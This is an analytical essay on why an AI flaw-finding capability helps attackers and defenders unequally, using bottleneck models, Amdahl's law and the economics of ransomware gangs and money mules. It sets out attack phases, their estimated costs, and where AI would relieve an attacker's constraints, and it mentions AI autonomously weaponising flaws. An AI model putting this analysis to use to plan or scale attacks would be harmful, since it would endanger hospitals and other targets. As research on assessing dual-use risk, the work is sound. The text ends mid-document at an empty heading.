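# Which side's bottleneck a dual-use AI capability relieves

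## Dual-use skill, uplift and the constraint that limits each side

A dual-use AI capability is a skill of an AI system that can serve both attack and defence. The standard example, from computer security, is finding flaws in software, which helps both criminals who want to break in and people who want to repair the software first. How much the skill helps each side depends on what was holding that side back before, which engineers and economists call the binding constraint, or bottleneck.

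Suppose two organisations get the same flaw-finding model on the same day. One is a criminal group that extorts companies. It can write attack code, move through a network and collect a ransom, but it has run out of unknown flaws to exploit. The other is a hospital whose machines have 4,000 known flaws that nobody has fixed. In the first month, the model finds fifty new flaws for each of them. The group now has up to fifty ways into systems it could not enter before. The hospital now has 4,050 flaws to fix, but its two technicians still repair only as many machines as they did the month before.

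The hospital half of this case resembles real conditions. *Healthcare Organizations Find More Cyber Risks Than They Can Fix* (Kobus-McAllister, 2026) reports that healthcare providers dealt with 6.4% of their identified risks in the first half of 2026, against 23.3% a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), which reported the same figures from Fortified Health Security, adds that the average provider's count of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities rose by 60%. Fortified's researchers called this "the story of visibility outpacing capacity." At those rates, the amount of repair work held steady only if total findings grew about 3.6-fold, and it fell by more than half if they grew by just 60%. The list of open problems got longer in both cases. Fortified sells security services to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and its "risks" include stale passwords and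 careless suppliers as well as software flaws.

Equipment is part of the problem. *99% Of Healthcare Orgs Managing IoMT Devices with Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, in the HIPAA Journal, describes an analysis of 351 healthcare organisations by the security firm Claroty, which found that 99% had connected medical devices with flaws that attackers were already known to use. Interviewed by Zorz (2026) in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven noted that hospitals often run critical services on old systems and that downtime is very costly for them. Finding more flaws does not fix the ones already known, nor does it reduce hospitals' reliance on old systems that are costly to take offline.

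### Terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, a hospital's booking program might accept an over-long patient name and then run whatever code the name contains. An *exploit* is a method of using a vulnerability to attack a system, such as a script that sends an over-long name containing code that takes control of the server. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability; here it might be two lines that check the length of the name. *Patch deployment* means installing the patch on the machines that need it. After the booking program's maker publishes the patch, the hospital's servers will still run the old code until someone updates and restarts them.

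A *zero-day* vulnerability is unknown to those who could fix it, so the booking flaw is a zero-day while only the criminals know about it. An *N-day* is publicly known but not yet fixed everywhere. Once the maker announces the booking flaw, it is an N-day until every hospital has installed the patch.

Attackers exploit few zero-days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 seen in the previous four years. Google attributed nine of the 90 to confirmed or likely financially motivated groups, as TechInformed reported. Some of the others have no known culprit, so the true total for these groups may be higher. A small count does not prove a shortage, because N-days and stolen passwords may work well enough for criminals. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that vulnerable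 targets are plentiful and that the cost of skilled labour and exploit development limits cyberattacks. If they are right, the criminal group in the opening case is a possible attacker but not a typical one.

The remaining terms describe work and how to measure it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capability | A skill of an AI system that can serve both attack and defence | Reading the booking program's code and noticing the unchecked name |
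| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of test tasks that an AI system solves | A model that finds 80 of 100 planted flaws scores 80% |
| Uplift | How much more a given actor achieves with the AI system than with what it had before | A group goes from two break-ins a month to six |
| Stage | One step in the chain of work that an attack or a defence must complete | Testing a patch before release |
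| Throughput | The number of finished results a chain of stages delivers per unit of time | Thirty machines patched per week |
| Binding constraint | The stage or resource whose expansion would raise throughput, while expanding any other would not | Two technicians, with finished patches waiting for them |
| Next constraint | The stage that becomes binding after relief of the present one, and so caps the gain | With ten technicians, the few night hours when wards can spare their machines |
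| Backlog | Work that has arrived at a stage and is waiting | The hospital's 4,000 known flaws |
| Coverage | The share of a defender's code, machines or accounts that anyone inspects or protects at all | A hospital scans its servers but none of its infusion pumps |
| Maintainer | A person, often a volunteer, who decides on and publishes changes to an open-source program | The one programmer who looks after a file-compression library |

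Uplift depends on who uses the model and on the baseline for comparison, whereas a model's benchmark score is the same for every user.

### Two chains of work

An attacker's work, in simplified form, runs through five stages:

1. Choose a target that is worth the trouble and within reach.
2. Find a vulnerability in something the target runs.
3. Write an exploit for it.
4. Break in, and move through the network to whatever is worth stealing or locking.
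5. Profit, by collecting a ransom or selling the data.

A defender's work has four:

1. Find the vulnerability.
2. Confirm it, which means reproducing it, judging how serious it is and throwing out false alarms and duplicates.
3. Fix it, by writing a patch and testing that the patch breaks nothing else.
4. Install the fix on every machine that needs it.

Finding a vulnerability appears in both lists, and it is the step in each chain where a flaw-finding model helps. A single criminal group can carry out a whole attack, buying any parts it lacks, and it can skip the finding step by using an N-day that somebody else has published. The defender's chain usually crosses several organisations. An outside researcher finds the flaw, a maintainer or manufacturer confirms and fixes it, and the hospital installs the fix. The hospital controls little besides the last step, so it benefits from faster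 finding only after the work has passed through the other organisations' queues.

### The argument

1. An attack produces a result only when someone has completed every stage of its chain, and the same goes for a defence.
2. The binding constraint sets the throughput of a chain. Extra capacity at any other stage adds little or nothing.
3. An AI capability adds capacity at particular stages.
4. The attackers' binding constraint often sits at a different stage from the defenders'.

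Therefore the same capability, with the same benchmark score, can give one side a large uplift and the other almost none.

The binding constraint sets throughput almost by definition, and a small formal model can put numbers on it. This is harder to apply in practice because one skill may help at more than one stage. For example, a hospital could use its flaw-finding model to sort the 4,000 known flaws by whether an attacker could actually reach them, and its two technicians would then spend their week better. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the two sides' constraints differ. That is an empirical question, and the answer can vary between gangs, between hospitals and from year to year.

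The argument does not inherently favour attackers. The flaw-finding model helps a software company that ships automatic updates within hours and has programmers to spare. It does almost nothing for a gang that has a hundred unused flaws and nobody who can write exploits.

There is a good case, however, for counting a score equally for attack and defence by default. Both sides read the same code and look for the same mistake, and the model finds it for whoever asks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers, describes the cyber capabilities of advanced models as "inherently dual-use". A defender who repairs a flaw also takes it away from the attacker, so the two sides are in a race, and speeding both up equally seems neutral. Bottlenecks also shift. A general model that finds flaws can also write code, and an assessor who says today that defenders gain little may be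 wrong after the next release. Anyone can also rerun a benchmark, whereas estimates of a criminal gang's staffing are mostly guesswork.

Some defenders are limited mainly by how quickly they can find flaws. Murphy and Stone recount how Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a database engine, that human reviewers had missed, and patched it before release. When a defender can confirm a flaw, fix it and install the fix that quickly, a better finder helps it about as directly as it helps an attacker who is short of flaws. The hospital can't complete those steps that quickly. An assessor who gives both sides equal weight is therefore assuming that both are short of the same thing. An assessor who knows neither side's bottleneck has reason to allow a wide range of possible uplifts for each, which is different from believing that they are equal.

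### Earlier work on who gains from knowledge

Scholars of international relations have long used the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending, including with weapons such as the machine gun. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) applied it to cybersecurity and asked what happens as both sides invest more. In Murphy and Stone's summary, extra investment tends to favour the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

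Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied the term to a piece of knowledge, asking whether publishing it helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent the misuse. OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, prompted the paper. Critics of the decision used arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish the flaws they find after warning the manufacturer. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments would apply to AI.

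Their framework starts from what each side would have known anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. An attacker who would soon have discovered the method alone gains little from reading about it. The second factor is the capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, since a paper is useless to someone who cannot follow it or lacks the equipment. Together, these factors imply that the largest gains go to actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have found it themselves. They add that defenders also need people available to work on a solution, and that an effective solution must exist and be practical to spread.

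These conditions vary from field to field. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key and the lock it opens. Fixing the flaw meant replacing the lock system in each building. Plans for a uranium centrifuge help a country make a bomb but do not help its neighbour design a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe treated software as the favourable case, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

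The paper already contains much of the bottleneck argument. Its "counterfactual possession" is the baseline in the definition of uplift, and its cost of spreading a solution corresponds to patch deployment. Its weak point is the assumption that software is easy to repair, which fits a phone that updates itself overnight far better than a hospital scanner. The paper also weighs disclosures one at a time, whereas an AI capability produces a stream of findings, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a 2026 effort to find flaws in widely used software. A maintainer who needs a week per patch can fix one flaw quickly but can't keep up with three hundred, so the analysis must also include throughput and backlog.

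### The International AI Safety Report 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest recent review of the question, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on guidance from more than 100 experts and concluded that it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. Finding vulnerabilities quickly lets attackers exploit them and lets defenders patch them first. Bengio and colleagues think the balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

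They are also cautious about test results. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers planted in real software. But most evaluations test isolated skills rather than a whole attack, and success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to cases where the attacker cannot see the code. Performance also varies within one kind of test. A system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

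Bengio and colleagues' evidence stops before December 2025, when they knew of no real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. In May 2026, *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) described the first known case of an attacker developing a zero-day exploit with AI. In September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. By November, Google was reporting an AI framework that had autonomously weaponised flaws in real attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Attackers now get more from AI than Bengio and colleagues could record, notably in writing exploits. Whether AI now helps attackers more than defenders also depends on how much faster defenders became at confirming flaws,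 fixing them and installing the patches over the same months.

Bengio and colleagues identify one constraint that affects only defenders. There is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors, where a faulty tool could stop essential services. Attackers can use whatever works and tolerate failures. A hospital would therefore gain little from a model with a higher score, because it still could not show that the tool was safe to use.

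## Why equal skill gives unequal uplift

The bottleneck argument is easier to check with numbers in it. Give every stage in a chain a capacity, meaning the most work it can complete in a month, and count all the capacities in the same unit, here one flaw carried through that stage. Over the long run the chain can deliver no more than its slowest stage:

T = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

T is the throughput, c₁ to cₙ are the capacities of the n stages, and "min" picks the smallest of them.

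Managers know this rule from *The Goal*, Eliyahu Goldratt's 1984 novel about a failing factory, which set out his "theory of constraints". Goldratt's advice was to find the constraint, get as much out of it as possible, run everything else at its pace, add capacity to it, and then look again, because the constraint has probably moved. Running everything else at the constraint's pace suits a factory, where half-finished goods only cost money to store, better than it suits security. If a hospital can install fifteen fixes a month and stops looking for flaws once it has found fifteen, it leaves the rest for attackers to find and can't pick the worst fifteen from a longer list.

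### Four chains, one better finder

Suppose a new AI model multiplies everyone's capacity to find flaws by five and changes nothing else. The four actors below are invented. The two gangs have no trouble choosing targets, so their chains don't include that stage.

| Actor | Capacity per month | Throughput before | Throughput after | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang short of flaws | find 2, exploit 5, break in 8, cash out 6 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 times |
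| Hospital and its suppliers | find 60, confirm 40, fix 25, install 15 | 15 | 15 | none |
| Software vendor | find 10, confirm 60, fix 50, install 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 times |
| Gang short of money launderers | find 30, exploit 20, break in 12, cash out 4 | 4 | 4 | none |

The gang that had too few flaws to exploit now finds ten a month, but its exploit writers can handle only five, so half go unused. A model that multiplied the number of flaws it found by 2.5 would have helped it just as much.

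The hospital and its suppliers now find 300 flaws a month instead of 60, but they still install 15 fixes. Staff check 40 findings a month, so the backlog of unconfirmed findings grows by 260 a month, up from 20. The later backlogs grow at the same rate as before, with 15 more confirmed flaws waiting for a fix each month and 10 more finished fixes waiting to be installed. Installation is the binding constraint, so doubling the number of people who confirm flaws would slow the growth of the fastest-growing backlog without increasing the number of fixes installed.

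Between the software vendor and the money-laundering gang, the advantage goes to the vendor instead. The vendor can handle far more flaws than it finds, from confirming them to shipping the fixes, so it gets the full factor of five. The gang already breaks into three times as many companies as it can turn into cash, so finding more flaws doesn't help it collect more money.

A short formula covers all of these cases. Let f be an actor's capacity to find flaws, m the smallest capacity anywhere else in its chain, and k the factor by which AI multiplies finding. Then

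uplift = min(k × f, m) / min(f, m)

When f is larger than m, any improvement in finding gives an uplift of 1 (no change). When f is smaller, the uplift grows with k until it reaches m/f and then stops. An assessor may learn something about k from a benchmark, but f and m depend on the user and can't be measured by testing the model.

### What one more unit is worth

Economists and engineers have a name for the value of relaxing a constraint slightly: its shadow price. AIMMS, a maker of optimisation software, defines it as the rate at which the objective changes when the limit rises by one unit. For a chain of stages, the objective is throughput and the limits are the capacities, so the shadow price of stage i is

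λᵢ = ∂T/∂cᵢ

which equals 1 if stage i is the only smallest stage and 0 if some other stage is smaller. For the gang short of flaws, one more flaw a month is worth one more attack, and one more exploit writer is worth nothing. For the hospital and its suppliers, only installation has a price above zero.

*Decision Models*, a set of lecture notes, shows how this works for a shelving manufacturer whose two models, S and LX, compete for the same machines. The company can assemble 1,400 LX shelves, but its best plan calls for only 650 because it runs out of capacity on the machines that form the metal. Since 750 units of assembly capacity already sit idle, adding another would be worth nothing. One more unit of forming capacity would let the company make two more LX shelves and earn an extra $490. After about 58 extra units, the stamping machines are full too, and further forming capacity is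 worth nothing.

The gang's gain stops for the same reason. Each extra flaw it finds allows one more attack until it finds five a month, and a sixth adds none. A small trial of an AI tool could therefore overstate or understate the tool's benefit. An assessor who gave this gang one extra flaw and scaled up the result would expect a fivefold improvement in finding flaws to produce ten attacks a month, twice the real figure. At the hospital, the same assessor would see no benefit from better finding and might dismiss the tool, although it could help considerably once the hospital had solved its installation problem.

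After the improvement, the software vendor finds 50 flaws a month and fixes 50, so both stages limit how many it repairs. Raising either capacity by one would not increase repairs, but raising both by one would add one repair a month. Losing one unit of capacity at either stage would still reduce repairs by one. *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* defines a separate "buying" price for cases where gaining a unit and losing one have different values. A company in this position could test improvements one at a time, find that none of them works, and wrongly conclude that it has no bottleneck.

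### Elapsed time

When an attacker and a defender race over the same flaw, the right measure is how long the job takes from start to finish, not monthly throughput. Every step adds to that time, including the quick ones.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, worked through a problem of this kind in the 1960s. Some of his contemporaries wanted to make computers faster by having many processors share the work. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs were "housekeeping", which seemed to have to run in sequence. Even if a special-purpose machine halved that share, he estimated, the overhead alone would limit the gain to between five and seven times. Effort spent on parallel processing was "wasted" unless the sequential part sped up nearly as much. His paper has no equations, but what people now call Amdahl's law is usually written like this:

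S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time spent on the improved step, s is how many times faster that step becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose finding a flaw takes 70% of an attacker's time, and AI makes it ten times faster. The attacker's whole job then takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its former time, so it is 2.7 times faster. If finding the flaw takes only 10% of a defender's time, the same improvement cuts the defender's job to 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 of its former time, which makes it 1.1 times faster. If both jobs used to take 100 days and both sides start on the same day, the attacker now finishes on day 37 and the defender on day 91, so the attack works for 54 days before the fix is in place. Even if AI found flaws instantly, the attacker would be only 3.3 times faster and the defender 1.11 times, because the other steps would take as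 long as before.

Under Amdahl's law a faster step always helps a little, whereas under the minimum rule it may not help at all. The two rules suit different workplaces. The minimum rule fits an organisation in which each stage has its own staff, who all work at once and can't do each other's jobs. Amdahl's law fits a single team that does every step in turn. If the gang short of flaws were such a team, and could find two flaws a month by doing nothing else, write five exploits a month by doing nothing else, and so on, then each attack would take it

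1/2 + 1/5 + 1/8 + 1/6 ≈ 0.99 months.

When finding flaws is five times faster, the total falls to 0.59 months, an uplift of about 1.7 instead of 2.5. The same calculation for the hospital and its suppliers gives an uplift of 1.10 instead of none, because people who used to look for flaws can now install fixes. The gap is smaller but remains. Real organisations lie somewhere in between, because a freed-up security researcher can probably help confirm other people's findings but can't restart an infusion pump on a ward she has no access to.

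Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. Computer scientists later objected that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones early. Attackers might likewise go after software that used to be too tedious to examine, and measuring the time per attack would then understate their gain. The law also leaves out time spent waiting in line, which needs a queueing model. When findings arrive faster than people can check them, each one may wait longer than before, even though it took less time to find.

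### When stages can partly replace each other

The minimum rule assumes that no amount of extra finding can make up for a shortage at another stage. That is too strict. A gang that finds ten flaws can pick the five that are easiest to exploit, and its exploit writers will get through those more quickly. Economists handle partial replacement with a formula that has a *constant elasticity of substitution*. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use it to study how automation affects economic growth. In its simplest version, with Y for output and Y₁ to Yₙ for the amounts of each task done, it reads

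Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r + … + Yₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one task can replace another. More exactly, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that accompanies a 1% change in the rate at which one can replace the other. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If every task but one were done in infinite quantity, output would equal only the amount of the remaining task. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the minimum rule.

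Applying the formula to two of the invented actors, with finding multiplied by five and equal weight on every stage, gives these uplifts:

| σ | Gang short of flaws | Hospital and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum rule) | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.96 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Unlimited (stages simply add up) | 1.38 | 2.71 |

The row for 0.5 matches the single team in Amdahl's law exactly, because the formula then adds up the time per flaw at each stage. At σ = 1 the bottleneck argument fails, because the same improvement gives everybody the same uplift, whatever their other capacities. Above 1 the hospital gains more than the gang, because finding flaws was already its largest capacity. That is not a realistic description of hospital security, where finding a flaw protects no patient until someone fixes it. But people who measure defence by counting the flaws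 found are in effect using the bottom row.

So a lot depends on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 for the substitution between capital and labour, along with newer estimates from 0.4 to 0.7, and argue that such figures are upper limits for the substitution between tasks. They also point out that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since dropped to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. One would expect this with σ below 1, because when one input becomes very plentiful, people spend less on it in total and the scarce inputs take a larger share.

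All of this evidence concerns the American economy, and hacking may be different. There is still reason to expect a low σ in security, because the stages have to happen in order. Somebody has to know about a flaw before it can be patched, and the patch has no effect until it is installed. The argument also doesn't need σ to be exactly 0.3, since the gang's uplift is clearly larger than the hospital's for any σ from zero to a half.

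Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the more basic objection that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and probably underestimates how general-purpose AI will be. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. The equivalent objection in security is that a model good enough to find five times as many flaws will also affect other stages of the work. If it multiplied capacity at every stage by five, the gang would go from 2 attacks to 10 and the hospital from 15 fixes to 75, an uplift of five for both.

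This is a fair criticism of the worked examples, which are deliberately narrow. It is weaker against the general rule, in which each stage can have its own multiplier:

T = min(k₁c₁, k₂c₂, …, kₙcₙ)

Suppose the model multiplies the capacity for finding flaws by five and doubles the capacity for other keyboard work, which is writing exploits, confirming flaws and writing fixes. The gang then has capacities of 10, 10, 8 and 6 and completes 6 attacks, three times as many as before. The hospital and its suppliers have capacities of 300, 80, 50 and 15 and still install 15 fixes. A more general model widens the gap here because the hospital's bottleneck is installation, the one stage the model doesn't speed up. Bayesian Investor's objection is strongest if AI soon takes over installation too. Similarly, growth in Jones and Tonetti's own simulations explodes only after automation has reached the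 last weak links.

### Several ways in, and many doors to close

A chain also assumes that there is only one way to do each job, but attackers often have several. The criminal gang could log in with stolen passwords instead of finding and exploiting flaws. If it can buy ten working passwords a month, it already has twelve ways in (ten passwords and two flaws), but it can cash out only six break-ins a month. Multiplying its flaw-finding by five would give it fifteen ways in without raising its income. With only one password a month, the same improvement would take it from three attacks to six. The 2.5 in the first table is therefore right only for a gang with no other way in, and an assessor who studies only the flaw-finding route could badly overestimate what the model is worth to criminals.

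Jones and Tonetti allow for this by modeling several procedures for the same task, such as tilling a field by hand, with an ox or with a GPS-guided tractor, and assuming that people use the cheapest. The task is still essential even though no single procedure is.

Defenders have the opposite problem, because any route they leave open may be enough for the attacker. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the underlying structures in 1983, in work on goods shared by a whole community. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer systems, using the example of a walled city. If safety depends on the wall's total strength, everyone's work adds up (total effort). If the enemy climbs over the wall at its lowest point, only the smallest contribution matters (weakest link). If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters (best shot). For two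 people who put in efforts x₁ and x₂, the formulas are x₁ + x₂, min(x₁, x₂) and max(x₁, x₂).

Varian shows that when effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, since each newcomer may make the least effort. Computer networks have a similar problem. Suppose a hospital has 200 machines, any one of which would let an attacker in if it were out of date, and each has an independent 99% chance of being up to date. The chance that all 200 are up to date is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Even after the hard work of raising the share of patched machines from 90% to 99%, the hospital would still be open to attack most of the time.

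Incentives also matter, because defenders may not use the capacity they have. Grossklags (2008), who studied these three structures as "security games", began by observing that most people say they are interested in security but don't protect their systems, even though the tools are readily available.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits to society as a whole, because useful work needs every link, but may bring the harms forward, because breaking a single link can do great damage. His example is someone who uses a model with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.

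Defenders also have an easier option, because they can stop an attack by blocking any one of the steps it depends on. For example, tested offline backups often let a hospital recover without paying a ransom, however the gang got in. AI that finds flaws does not weaken this defense.

Varian also has a model of direct conflict, and its result counts against the bottleneck argument. The chance that the system fails depends on "net effort", the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Let c and d be the costs of a unit of effort for the defender and the attacker, and v and w what each stands to gain. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter him. If it is larger, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. An AI system that cut both costs by the same proportion would leave that comparison unchanged, so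 equal skill would be neutral. But the model treats all effort as the same kind of work. If finding flaws is most of an attacker's work and a small part of a defender's, the same tool cuts d far more than c, and c/v can go from smaller than d/w to larger.

### Better findings, and outputs in different units

In the worked examples, AI delivers more findings of the same quality. A better model may instead deliver more accurate ones, which can help at a later stage. Suppose a team can check 40 reports a month and half of them are false alarms, so it confirms 20 real flaws. If a better model raises the share of real flaws to 90%, the team confirms 36 with the same effort. If confirmation was the team's bottleneck, an improvement in finding has raised its output by a factor of 1.8.

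Better information can help even when throughput stays the same. The hospital that installs 15 fixes a month is safer if those 15 close the holes that attackers would have used. Quality matters to attackers too, since one flaw in a product that thousands of companies run is more useful to them than ten in obscure programs. The minimum rule counts all flaws as equal, so it leaves out both effects.

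Counting installations can understate how many flaws the hospital can fix, because suppliers often bundle several fixes into one update, which takes little longer to install than a single fix. If each of the hospital's 15 monthly installations carried two fixes, it could install 30 fixes a month. The bottleneck would then be its suppliers, who can write only 25, and the hospital would fix 25 flaws a month instead of 15 without any AI.

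Finally, a gang produces successful attacks and a defender produces repaired flaws, so the ratio of their uplifts does not measure the change in risk. The software vendor goes from 10 repaired flaws a month to 50, and the gang short of flaws goes from 2 successful attacks to 5, so the vendor's uplift is twice the gang's. Whether the public is safer depends on how many attacks the 40 additional repairs prevent. If one in a hundred of those flaws would have been exploited, and each exploited flaw would have led to three successful attacks, the repairs prevent 1.2 attacks a month while the gang adds 3. If one in twenty would have been exploited, the repairs prevent 6, and the same uplifts reduce the number of attacks instead of increasing it.

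## What limits attackers, and which limits AI relieves

The gangs' shortages of flaws or money launderers in the worked examples were assumptions. Real gangs don't publish their staffing or accounts, so researchers have had to infer what limits them from indirect evidence, such as the price of stolen passwords and the number of known flaws that nobody exploits.

### What thirteen attacks would cost to repeat

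Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates of what attacks require. It covers thirteen attacks from 2010 onwards that did, or could have done, exceptional damage, including the Stuxnet worm, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Ten offensive security experts from Google estimated what it would take a Google security expert of median skill to repeat each attack without AI.

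Each expert estimated the working days and direct expenses that each phase of two attacks would take. The phases come from a standard description of cyberattacks by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Seven attacks had two experts each. The other six had one, with a second expert commenting on the estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

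| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares the exploit and the malware | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to run code on the target | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
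| Delivery | Gets the malware to the target | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | Directs the malware from outside | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

At 250 working days a year, weaponization takes about 103 days of work and installation about four. SolarWinds accounts for most of the cost of the actions-on-objectives phase. Without it, that phase averages 11.00% of resources and costs $16,500.

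Rodriguez and colleagues describe their highest figures as averages over the attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck. This can't be right for the percentages, because installation averages 3.20% and a phase needs at least 10% to count as a bottleneck. The seven percentages also add up to about 100%, so they are almost certainly averages over all thirteen attacks.

The same team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The model therefore did best at a skill that matters mainly during installation and command and control, which together take less than a tenth of an attacker's resources. The cost estimates are less outdated than the test scores, which are badly out of date because attackers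 have since used AI to write exploits for real attacks.

The thirteen attacks are unusual, since most needed months of preparation and governments carried out several of them. A Google engineer earning $500,000 is also an odd proxy for a ransomware gang. The list of phases ends when the attacker has stolen or destroyed something. It has no phase for turning stolen data into money, so this method could not have identified money laundering as a bottleneck.

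### Expensive phases and binding constraints

The phase an attacker spends the most on may not be the one that limits how many attacks it completes. A restaurant, for example, may spend more on staff than on anything else and still be limited by its number of tables.

The two coincide when money can buy every input at a steady price. The attacker's budget is then the limit, so making attacks cheaper lets the attacker carry out more of them. Amdahl's law gives the uplift, with each phase's share of the cost in place of its share of the time. If the average shares are treated as one typical attack, an AI system that made weaponization free would let the same budget pay for 1.56 times as many attacks. Free reconnaissance would give 1.24 times as many, and free installation 1.03. For such an attacker, the ranking in the table is also a ranking of where AI would help most.

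Cost is a poor guide to what limits an attacker when the attacker can't buy more of some input. If a gang has only enough money launderers for four attacks a month, free exploits would save it a lot of money but wouldn't let it attack more often. The launderers might even charge very little, which would put them near the bottom of a table of costs. Trusted partners are hard to buy in a business where everyone is a criminal, and so is access to one particular ministry. Even a rich government can't double its staff of good exploit writers in a month.

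The 10% threshold also makes bottlenecks common. Splitting the cost evenly across seven phases would give each about 14%, so a phase can cost less than average and still count as a bottleneck. The thirteen attacks have 34 bottlenecks, an average of 2.6 each, whereas a chain under the minimum rule usually has one. Rodriguez and colleagues' definition works well for their purpose, which was to find the phases that AI could make much cheaper, but it identifies binding constraints only for attackers whose only real shortage is money.

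### Stolen passwords and the people who move the money

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that online bank thieves had a different shortage, of people who could turn a reversible transfer into an irreversible one so that the thief could keep the money. In the United States, a bank must refund a consumer whose money a thief transfers with a stolen password, so banks make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

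A money mule, often someone who answered an advertisement for work at home, passes stolen money on to the thief. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives an example in which a thief moves $9,000 from a stolen account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, the thief has $8,100, and the mule owes $8,100.

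Stolen banking passwords were plentiful. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 of them, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer. Emptying every account would therefore have taken about 300,000 mules a year for that network alone. Cisco said in a report that the ratio of stolen passwords to available mules "could be as high as" 10,000 to 1. Florêncio and Herley took the figure from that report, and people often repeat it without the qualification.

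The low price of stolen passwords is also evidence of a shortage of mules, but it is weak evidence. A price of $5 for the password to an account holding $5,000 would suggest that the difficult part comes after the password is stolen. In one set of offers, however, sellers asked $500 for accounts said to hold $10 million, while in another they asked $163 million for accounts said to hold $5.3 billion, about 600 times as much per dollar in the accounts. These were asking prices, and as far as Florêncio and Herley knew, nobody had published a report of a completed sale. In earlier work, they had also suggested another explanation for low prices, that criminals cheat one another so often that nobody will pay much for a password.

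The reversals are better evidence. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) lists five thefts from small businesses in which banks blocked or recovered about $4.0 million of $5.0 million. It concludes that a small fall in the number of stolen passwords would not reduce fraud, because thieves would still have more than their mules could use. By the same reasoning, an AI system that doubled the supply of stolen passwords would not have increased fraud.

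Florêncio and Herley limited their claim to the bank accounts of American consumers, and crime has changed since, so the mule shortage of 2010 does not describe all cybercrime today. A company that pays a ransom in cryptocurrency sends the money itself, and no bank can reverse the payment. Ransomware gangs still have to turn the cryptocurrency into spendable money, but they don't need a mule for every victim.

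### The banks behind spam

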